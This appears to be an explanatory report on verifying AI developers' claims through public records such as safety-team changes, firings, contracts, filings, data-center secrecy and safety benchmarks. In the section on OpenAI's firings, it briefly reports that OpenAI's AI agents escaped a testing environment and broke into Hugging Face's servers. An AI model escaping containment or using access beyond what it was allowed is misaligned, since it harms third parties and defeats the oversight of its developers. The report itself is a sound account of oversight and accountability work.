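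This evidence is good enough to conclude that the Superalignment team did not get what OpenAI had led people to expect. Nearly all of it came from people inside the company, because satellite images and power contracts can't show which team is using a site's chips.

That summer Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This promise is harder to check than the original because a single research team can say whether it received its chips, whereas company-wide "safety efforts" could include testing products before release or running the filters that block harmful requests. The original four years end in July 2027, but outsiders can judge the result only if OpenAI publishes how it divides its compute and what it counts as safety. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had recommended a detailed accounting of compute, at least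 for a single project.

### What happens when a safety team closes?

Superalignment was the first of three teams that OpenAI closed in less than two years. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. Miles Brundage, first author of that 2020 report, had led the work and was leaving. In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. Intelligibberish reports that the team had seven members, whom OpenAI moved to other parts of the company. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist".

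Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller* accuses developers of forming safety teams, citing them as proof of responsibility, and then dissolving them under pressure to release products. OpenAI called the February closure a "routine reorganization".

Closing a team hardly changes the headcount by itself. Even if all seven members of Mission Alignment had given up safety work, OpenAI's total would have fallen from about 200 to 193. On McAleese's definition, it might not have changed at all, because the team's job of keeping the company's work in line with its mission of benefiting humanity isn't necessarily technical research. Members of a closed team may also continue the same work elsewhere. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey that spring, OpenAI still listed subteams or projects for preparedness, interpretability and several other kinds of safety research.

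Disbanding a safety team also reduces its members' influence, which may be harder to measure than headcount. A separate team has a leader who can ask for chips, object to a release and resign in public if nobody listens. Seven people spread across product teams have less of that influence, even if each spends as many hours on safety as before. The loss was greater when OpenAI closed Superalignment than when it closed Mission Alignment, because OpenAI had attached a specific promise to Superalignment and both of that team's leaders left.

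After a team closes, outsiders can check where its members went, at least if the team was small. Their online profiles will usually show within a year who stayed, who left and who moved to a different kind of job. OpenAI's description would look fair if five of seven people had moved to other safety teams, but the critics would have a better case if most were working on products. This check takes more work than counting team names, but it tracks the people who did the research.

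### Departures and dismissals

Researchers who leave a developer sometimes explain why, and their explanations can be more informative than the change in headcount. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team in February 2026, described "constant pressures to set aside what matters most" in a departure letter quoted by Intelligibberish. The letter is evidence that a senior insider felt such pressure, but not of what Anthropic had set aside.

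A count of safety staff can miss important departures. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, announced in a post that drew 159 million views. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so the resignation would not have changed Anthropic's safety headcount. Coxon's warnings still carry some weight, because people who resign from a fast-growing company usually give up a high salary and sometimes valuable shares. They are therefore more likely to believe what they say, though they may still be wrong.

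Dismissals are harder to interpret because both the company and the former employee have reasons to defend themselves. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

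Much of the dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was their technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports what each of the three said about being fired. OpenAI told Balesni that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. It told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and couldn't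 get IT to remove it. All three think the stated reasons were pretexts.

OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the recommendations the three had made in an open letter and wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the firings.

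Neither side disputes that OpenAI was unhappy with how the researchers handled information, and by Balesni's and Korbak's accounts this included their contact with outside safety groups. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether OpenAI would have enforced it against someone less outspoken. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies, and OpenAI has published few specifics. Firing three people in the same week over different incidents looks more like a deliberate decision than three unrelated cases, but one internal investigation could also have uncovered all three incidents.

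Losing three people reduces a headcount of 200 by 1.5%, or a headcount of 15 by a fifth. The effect on their former colleagues could matter more. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings was discouraging people from speaking freely about safety. If they are right, outsiders will hear less from OpenAI's staff, and fewer complaints won't necessarily mean fewer problems. Nearly everything the public knows about the missing compute for Superalignment came from current and former employees.

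Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut ties with METR can be checked. Altman had promised on September 12 to give outside evaluators more access, and OpenAI repeated the promise after the firings. Another METR report based on OpenAI's internal records would be good evidence that the relationship had survived. If a year passes without one, Balesni's fear will look more plausible, though METR might also have spent the time on other companies.

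## What do purchasing records and company accounts reveal?

When an AI developer buys or sells something, the other party also keeps a record of what each side promised and paid. Government buyers publish many of these records, and companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts. Both can help check claims about compute and money, and occasionally about capabilities.

### Contract ceilings and committed money

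In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under an agreement without changing it. When it announced OpenAI's agreement in June, the Pentagon said it was committing $1,999,998 at signing, about 1% of the ceiling.

Two federal websites cover most American government purchases. SAM.gov lists tenders, in which agencies describe what they want and invite offers. USAspending.gov lists the resulting awards, usually with several amounts for each contract. The potential amount is the total if the agency uses every option, and the current amount covers only the options used so far. The obligated amount is what the agency has legally committed, and outlays are what it has paid. A company publicizing a contract would probably mention only its potential amount of, for example,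 $200 million, even if the current amount were $50 million and the agency had obligated $12 million and paid $7 million.

The obligated amount is the best guide to how much an agency has ordered. Agencies add to it through modifications to the original award, so an observer has to look up the award's whole history. Defense contracts appear in the public data about 90 days late, and classified purchases don't appear at all.

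A search for a developer's name also misses purchases made through a reseller or a cloud company. Some deals involve almost no money. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1, so an agency with thousands of users could add only $1 to the spending records.

### What a purchase shows about ability

An agency that buys a model expects it to be useful, or at least worth trying. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements were for prototypes, so they are evidence that it wanted to find out what the models could do. All four had the same spending ceiling, so the amounts don't show which developer the Pentagon thought was ahead.

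A purchase is better evidence if the buyer tested the product first. A tender may require bidders to complete sample tasks, and an agency that buys from one company without competition may have to publish its reasons. But the tests cover only the buyer's own needs. A model that sorts maintenance records accurately enough for the Air Force could be poor at mathematics. The buyer may also have given more weight to price than to test results.

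Losing a contract is equally hard to interpret. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove restrictions on its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Low military sales of Claude after that would have reflected a dispute about permitted uses rather than a weakness in the model. The Pentagon's sworn statement about Grok is also a buyer's judgment, but the Pentagon made it while the government was defending Grok's developer in court.

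### Chinese plans for 115,000 restricted chips

Purchasing records can also show who is trying to get chips. A Chinese tender for a data center often gives the number of servers and sometimes the chip model. The owner usually needs the local government to approve the investment before building starts, and the approval document may describe the project's size, location and equipment.

In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. The plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that US rules had barred from sale to China. About 70% of the chips were meant for a single compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

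The documents contained no explanation of how the companies would get the chips, and Bloomberg could not establish that they had them. American officials' best guess was that China had about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in total, less than a quarter of what these projects alone would need. The companies could also have inflated their plans, since an ambitious application, like a grid request in Texas, costs little and may help a company obtain land or cheap power.

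Later estimates of smuggling make the plans look more plausible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. The officials' figure of 25,000 is near the bottom of that range. ChinaTalk puts the figure for 2025 at 312,000 H100-equivalents. If either central estimate is about right, 115,000 chips could have reached China, but that is not evidence that they went to Xinjiang.

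Cooling capacity at the Yiwu compound offers a more direct test. The compound's share of the chips would be about 80,000. At 700 watts each, plus the usual allowance for the rest of the servers, they would need about 98 megawatts of IT power. If the compound had cooling for only 20 megawatts, it could not be running them all. If it had enough cooling, the chips might still be Chinese ones, as at Huawei's Horinger campus.

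Customs records are better evidence that a delivery took place. Data companies collect and sell some countries' shipment records, which list the sender, the recipient and the product. Bloomberg used such records in 2024 to report that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia over five months. Each server can hold eight AI chips, so the shipments could have included nearly 9,000 chips.

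That method works only where shipment records are available and the sender describes the goods honestly. Most countries publish only totals, in categories that mix AI servers with other computers. Smugglers also have an incentive to mislabel a shipment or send it through a third country.

### How many AI chips does China have?

No customs office publishes this number, so ChinaTalk estimated it from four parts. The figures for legal imports come mostly from sellers' accounts, and those for Chinese-made chips come from company reports and shipment estimates. For smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, ChinaTalk ran simulations. A program picks a value for each unknown from a plausible range, adds up the values, and repeats this 200,000 times to show how widely the totals vary.

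| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. More than a third of the total is outside China, which leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country.

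The range for the total seems to come from adding up the four low ends and the four high ends. That is too wide for a 90% range if the four errors are independent, because all four are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. The usual rule for combining independent errors gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the errors may not be independent, since an analyst who underestimates how determined Chinese buyers are would underestimate both smuggling and renting.

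A single news story can also change the estimate a lot. The figure for chips smuggled in 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. More such cases have probably gone unnoticed, and the simulation's number for them is a guess.

Two other figures give some support. A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The ranges are so wide that such close agreement is partly luck. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the estimated 1.8 million inside China. If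 it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only about 800,000 H100s.

An estimate for the whole country helps little in checking one company's claim, such as DeepSeek's statement about the chips it trained on, but it is more useful for judging export controls. By these figures, China obtained about as much compute through smuggling as through legal imports, although the smuggling estimate ranges from less than half the legal total to almost three times that total.

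### Why a filing is better evidence than an announcement

Investors can sue over important misstatements in Anthropic's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as they can with SpaceX's, so lawyers, accountants and bankers all had reason to check the text. Anthropic filed the first version on October 26, 2026 and an amended one on November 2. On November 18, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026), so a false statement that affected what investors paid could be very expensive.

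The SEC does not certify that a filing is accurate. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Its latest quarterly figures were also unaudited. Courts generally give companies more leeway on opinions and forecasts than on statements about past facts, so legal risk is a stronger reason to trust a revenue figure than to trust a prediction about AI.

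A filing can correct earlier reports, as Anthropic's did for its third quarter. In late October, before the amendment, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The filing gave $16.956 billion and 15%, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The reported revenue was about 1% too low. The margins differed by four percentage points, though companies and journalists can adjust a margin differently.

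Successive versions of a filing are also worth comparing. Within a week, Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion. The "may imminently meet" warning about AI-driven acceleration was also new in the November version. Rijo reports that Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Investors learned that the company had such estimates, but they couldn't check them.

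### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Outside estimates from February and March ranged from 1,500 to 2,000. Either the company hired extremely fast or the estimates were too low. If Anthropic had 2,000 employees in February and its safety staff hasn't grown since, that staff's share of the workforce has fallen by about 60%.

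The accounts also allow a rough version of the revenue test for AI R&D automation. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, with 2,000 employees, and $17.0 billion in the third, with 5,300. Quarterly revenue per employee therefore rose by about a third, from $2.4 million to $3.2 million, so most of the revenue growth came with staff growth. This is weak evidence about automation, because many of the new employees may work in sales, and revenue can lag behind output when prices fall. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

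Researchers also proposed comparing spending on compute with spending on staff as an indicator of automation. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute in the third quarter under short-term commitments alone, while its personnel expenses for the first half of the year were $3.152 billion. The company spends far more on compute than on staff, but some of that compute is used to serve customers, so the comparison doesn't show how much research AI is doing.

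An outsider can also turn the $5.0 billion into a rough number of chips. Google's agreement to rent chips at Colossus 2 works out to about $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, $5.0 billion would rent about 200,000 chips for three months. If they were the newer Nvidia type, they would equal about half a million H100s, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2. Rental prices vary so much that the true number could easily be half or twice this, but the estimate requires no satellite images and includes compute at sites nobody has identified.

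Some disclosures are credible because they are embarrassing. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic said 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Satellite images and job advertisements could not have revealed this share. Some outside experts think much of this money came from distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers.

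### Warnings about AI in a share prospectus

Readers disagree about how frankly Anthropic's October filing described the dangers of its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the filing's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fried thought the company wanted every investor to know this. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic mentioned the risk only briefly, played it down, and tried to sound like a normal company. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complained that the filing said little about the risks to people other than investors.

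The warning is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe about extinction. As with SB Energy's warning about delays, a cautious lawyer would add the sentence whether or not the executives were worried. The length of the discussion may be more informative, since Anthropic could have written more. But a prospectus is meant to describe risks to shareholders, which partly explains why this one leaves out risks to other people.

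The filing is better evidence of what the company plans to do than of what its models can do. Mowshowitz says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company has little to gain from telling investors that its business depends on something so difficult unless it means to try. But an accountant has no way to check whether its models can already improve AI.

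### How firm are $895 billion in commitments?

In the November filing, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" for compute and infrastructure. Only $70 billion of this, or 8%, is due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The rest is spread over roughly two decades. The $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

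Totals of a company's commitments depend heavily on what people include. Anthropic left the overall figure blank in October, so readers added up the parts themselves. The investor Tomasz Tunguz counted $637 billion in computing commitments, while Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), even the official total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

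As with power contracts, the terms for cancelling matter as much as the total. Many of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments however little compute it uses, which makes them strong evidence that the company expects to need the capacity. The agreement with SpaceX is much looser because, as Fried notes, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX had reported $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic in its stock market filing. The companies then expanded the deal, and Anthropic's October filing said it expected payments to reach $3.1 billion a month and up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Three months at the highest rate is $9.3 billion, so less than 8% of the $120.5 billion may be firm at any one time.

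A letter of intent is weaker still, because it usually leaves both sides free to walk away. On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. Many people treated the $100 billion as settled.

Nvidia was more careful in its quarterly report that November, warning investors that there was no assurance of a final agreement. In December its chief financial officer said the companies still hadn't signed one. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round, and in March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia probably wouldn't invest the full $100 billion. The November report gave readers good reason to doubt the headline figure three months before the smaller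 deal.

The original announcement was good evidence that the two companies wanted to work together, since $30 billion is a very large investment, but it was a poor guide to the amount. The 10 gigawatts deserved even less confidence, because nobody had yet arranged sites, power and chips for most of that capacity.

### Checking a developer's claim in its supplier's accounts

OpenAI was a private company in 2025 and published no accounts, but some of its suppliers did. In September, OpenAI said its partnership with Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle's accounts report its remaining performance obligations, which are revenue that customers have contracted for but Oracle has not yet earned. These rose from $138 billion at the end of May to $455 billion at the end of August, an increase of $317 billion.

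That strongly supports OpenAI's statement. Oracle doesn't have to name the customer, and it said it had signed several large contracts that quarter, but the increase is hard to explain without a deal of about $300 billion. Few companies could have signed one that large. Accounting rules also generally keep a supplier from counting periods that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, so most of the $317 billion must have come from binding contracts rather than letters of intent.

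A binding contract can still fail if the customer runs out of money. By Oracle's figure, OpenAI has promised to pay it $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI would therefore have to grow or borrow enough to pay Oracle an average of more than four times its 2025 revenue every year.

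The same accounts show which supplier to examine for a given year. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft, including about 81% of the direct cost of providing OpenAI's products. Someone checking how much compute OpenAI had in 2025 would therefore learn more from Microsoft's accounts than from Oracle's, even though the Oracle contract got more attention.

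## How can a developer mislead outside observers?

Oracle's accounts were good evidence about its contract with OpenAI partly because OpenAI didn't write them. Developers have more control over many other public traces. They can conceal their work, exaggerate it, or give it a different name. Concealment is the best documented, because reporters have obtained many of the secrecy agreements. But few of the known cases show that anyone intended to deceive people who check claims about AI, rather than just hide a project from neighbors and competitors.

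### Data centers under other names

In December 2023 a development corporation in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, signed a nondisclosure agreement with Balloonist LLC that barred it from revealing even that there was a project. Balloonist was a shell company, a type of company that exists mainly on paper and can sign contracts or hold land for someone else. In July 2024 the city council approved an agreement with another shell company, Degas LLC, and neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data center. Meta confirmed in December 2025 that it was behind the $1 billion project. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reconstructed this history.

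There were earlier clues. In November 2024 the city created a special tax district for the project. The minutes again left out the data center, but the agreement mentioned one. Three months later the development corporation announced a "potential data center project", and in April 2025 a news report named Meta as the likely owner.

Balloonist had also signed an NDA with the city of Menomonie in February 2024. Two months later, Menomonie's council changed its land use rules so that "warehousing" included data centers. The city announced a $1.6 billion data center proposal in July 2025. Anyone who had connected Balloonist with Meta had a lead on who might be behind the proposal, though a shared shell company isn't proof.

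Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) are common in data center projects. Wisconsin Watch found them in four of the state's seven largest projects, though Port Washington, the site of a project for OpenAI and Oracle, said it had signed none. In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). In Louisiana, reporters used public records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, for projects of various kinds.

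Some of the Louisiana agreements used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel" for a 300-megawatt campus that Applied Digital is building near the town of Boyce. Officials signed the first of these agreements in December 2024, and the state announced the project about 17 months later, in May 2026. Crusoe needed less time than that to get the first phase at Abilene running. Elsewhere in the state, a resident asked a mayor and several legislators about a rumored project, but none would answer. Type Investigations (2026) reported that they had all signed NDAs. In February 2026 the governor announced that the project was a $12 billion Amazon data center.

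Land records often reveal the owner eventually. A Pennsylvania official who had kept Amazon's name secret under an NDA told Spotlight PA (2026) that "everybody knew it was Amazon anyway" once the deed was on record. Google is harder to identify because, according to Bloomberg reporter Michelle Ma, it registers land under other names, often environmental-sounding ones, such as Deep Meadows Ventures LLC. GIJN's *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*, a guide for journalists, recommends looking up such names in OpenCorporates, a database of company registrations, and then searching land records for other plots with the same mailing address.

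These searches identify a data center's owner, who may not be its user. If a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the deed, permits and power contract can all be accurate without mentioning the developer. A developer can also spread its chips across small sites. Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that obscure data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Ten sites of 90 megawatts each would have nearly as much power as Colossus 2, and news outlets might never report on some of them.

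### Are there good reasons for the secrecy?

Companies have ordinary reasons for hiding a project. Tricia Braun, who runs an industry coalition in Wisconsin, told Wisconsin Watch that a company doesn't want competitors to know where it is building or how fast. Landowners may raise their prices if they know the buyer is Meta. A published plan of a site's power and cooling could help a saboteur.

Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, says the NDA protects officials from unknowingly breaking insider trading rules. Plans for a new campus can affect the company's share price, so an official who knew about them and traded the shares could break those rules. Cummins concedes that "it just feels sneaky to people".

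These reasons are plausible, but they don't show that long secrecy is necessary. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the land, power and water agreements on its website. A few months of confidentiality while a company buys land is easier to justify than the 14 months that passed in Beaver Dam before officials mentioned a data center.

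Outsiders need to know the location and pace of construction to check a developer's claims. An NDA meant to keep this information from a competitor also keeps it from these outsiders, and for their purposes that effect matters more than the motive.

### State limits on secrecy agreements

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states proposed banning or limiting these NDAs, but by August 21, 2026, only Delaware's legislature had passed such a measure (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). In June, the state's Senate passed it 20 to 0 and its House 37 to 3 (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026). The bill bars state and local governments from signing NDAs that withhold from the public information about data centers able to use 100 megawatts or more (Delaware General Assembly, *Senate Bill 312*, 2026).

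Sexton (2026) reported in May that Florida also considered a ban, but its new data center law doesn't include one. A draft bill in North Dakota would go further than Delaware's by punishing the company. According to News From The States, a company that signed an NDA with an agency could not get a permit or zoning change from that agency and could lose a permit it already had.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred NDAs for data center projects by executive order on August 18, without waiting for the legislature. Operators will also have to report their yearly energy consumption and average hourly use at peak times to the state's environmental regulator (Pennsylvania governor's office, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply with Strict*, 2026). If the state publishes these figures for each site, they will be far better evidence of power use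 than a count of cooling fans.

### Projects and jobs that may not exist

The same announcement shows how many proposals are dropped before construction. Public databases listed more than 100 data center projects in Pennsylvania. Of these, 58 had discussed permits with the regulator, 15 had applied for at least one, and five had every permit they needed for their first phase.

Shapiro called most of the proposals speculative, according to FOX 29's *Gov. Shapiro signs executive order putting guardrails on Pennsylvania data centers* (2026). He was defending an order against such projects, but the counts are still useful because they come from the regulator's own dealings with builders. They don't show that anyone was lying, since some projects were probably too new to have reached the permit stage and others may have lost their financing or their customer. Like the speculative grid requests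 in Texas, they mainly show that it is easy to announce a project.

Announcements can also mislead observers about how a site will get its power. Cleanview found that companies had publicly mentioned renewable energy, hydrogen or nuclear power for nearly every project it reviewed, while almost all the equipment being installed in 2025 and 2026 ran on gas. GIJN quotes this finding as an example of greenwashing. The companies may still build what they mentioned, since the renewable capacity they have committed to is due in 2028 or later.

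A permit may cover more than a company ends up building, because it is easier to file one application for all phases of a campus. There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer seeking permits just to look bigger. Applicants often have a reason to look smaller, as with the gas plants first proposed for Oracle's New Mexico campus.

Job advertisements are much easier to inflate. Hunter Ng, a researcher at Baruch College, analyzed interview reviews on Glassdoor in 2024 and estimated that up to 21% of American job advertisements might be for jobs that the employer didn't intend to fill. Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, found a similar share, 18 to 22%, in its customers' records. Greenhouse's measure probably includes some real jobs that companies failed to fill, and Ng had to infer employers' intentions from applicants' accounts. Companies may post these advertisements to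 collect applications for later or to appear to be growing.

Neither estimate is specific to AI developers, and no public evidence shows that the leading ones post empty advertisements. If they did so at the general rate, a count of 50 research openings would include about ten empty ones. That wouldn't change the broad picture of a company's hiring, but it could invalidate an inference drawn from one or two unusual listings. A listing may be empty if it stays up for a year and nobody with a matching job appears on professional networking sites, although the company may just be struggling to find someone.

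### Changing what counts as safety

A developer can report more safety staff by counting more jobs as safety work, even if nobody's work has changed. It can also avoid saying how many safety staff it has. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news summaries, relayed a report in The Verge in which an anonymous source said that "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Musk answered on X that "everyone's job is safety" and pointed out that Tesla and SpaceX have no large separate safety department.

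Musk's argument about how to organize a company is reasonable, because engineers who build a product can do a lot to make it safe. But his statement is compatible with any number of people working on AI risks, including none, and outsiders could find only two or three safety staff at xAI. There is no proof that xAI or any other leading developer has renamed ordinary jobs to raise its safety headcount.

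Researchers can similarly present an improvement in a model's ability as an advance in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing". In *Safetywashing*, they tested whether benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) described as measuring safety actually measure general ability.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one ability score per model, using the combination that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0% that they had no overall relationship.

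A company could raise its score on either of two "alignment" tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, by training a larger model, and then describe the result as progress on alignment. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades models' answers in 80 conversations, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure both alignment tests were hard to distinguish from tests of ability.

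One objection is that few people would call Chatbot Arena a safety test. Another is that a more capable model may really be safer in some ways, for example because it makes fewer careless mistakes. Ren and colleagues accept that ability can reduce accidents, but argue that safety research should produce gains that more capable models wouldn't bring anyway.

Later work has found further problems with safety scores. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of these tests and found significant shortcomings. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of agents' behavior and asks whether each is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share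 of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

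The link with ability also depends on the scoring method. The correlation between R-Judge and a general knowledge test was 0.76 using F1, but only 0.16 using the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared. Small samples can mislead, since the second correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models.

A developer could also mislead observers by choosing a test that favors its model. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless records in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may be partly due to a lack of capability, since a model that tries to do harm and fails gets the same score as one that refuses.

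Safety research can still produce gains separate from those in general ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that ability and safety are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general improvement would predict. None of these studies shows that a developer deliberately presented greater ability as greater safety, but they give outsiders good reason to ask for the test, the scoring method and the results on other tests before accepting a claim that a model is safer.

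### What would a false trace cost?

The table gives a rough ranking of public traces by how much it would cost to produce a false one.

| Trace | Cost of a false one |
|---|---|
| Job advertisement | Almost nothing |
| Announcement of a site | Almost nothing, unless investors rely on it |
| Grid request in Texas | At least $100,000, plus rights to the land |
| Air permit application | Fees, engineers' time and possible prosecution |
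| Power contract with minimum payments | Up to billions of dollars over its term |
| Stock market filing | Potentially billions of dollars in damages |
| A gigawatt of working equipment | About $26 billion to $38 billion |

The last row uses two of Epoch AI's estimates. Meta's Prometheus had cost $18 billion for 691 megawatts, according to 404 Media, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. Colossus 2 works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. A decoy without chips would be cheaper, because servers are most of the expense, but its buildings, coolers and substations would still cost billions.

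Traces that are expensive to produce are hard to exaggerate, but the expense does little to stop a developer from hiding them. A gigawatt campus is too big to conceal from satellites, but a developer can keep its name off the deed by using a shell company, which costs a few hundred dollars to register. Finding a large site is therefore strong evidence that someone has a lot of compute, but failing to find one linked to a developer is only weak evidence that the developer lacks it.

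Suppose a developer says it has no large sites beyond the known ones. If that is true, a search has a 95% chance of finding no others in its name. If it is false, the chance might still be 60%, because the other sites could be in the name of a landlord or a shell company. An empty search would multiply the odds that the statement is true by only about 1.6.

A trace can also lose value when companies learn that analysts are watching it. In the earlier example, a job advertisement for a certain Nvidia skill multiplied the odds that a company used Nvidia chips by 50, because companies without the chips had only a 1% chance of posting it. If companies without the chips began posting it to impress investors, raising their chance to 10%, the advertisement would multiply the odds by only five. Z.ai's boast about Chinese chips in a job posting suggests that some companies already write job postings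 partly for readers other than applicants.

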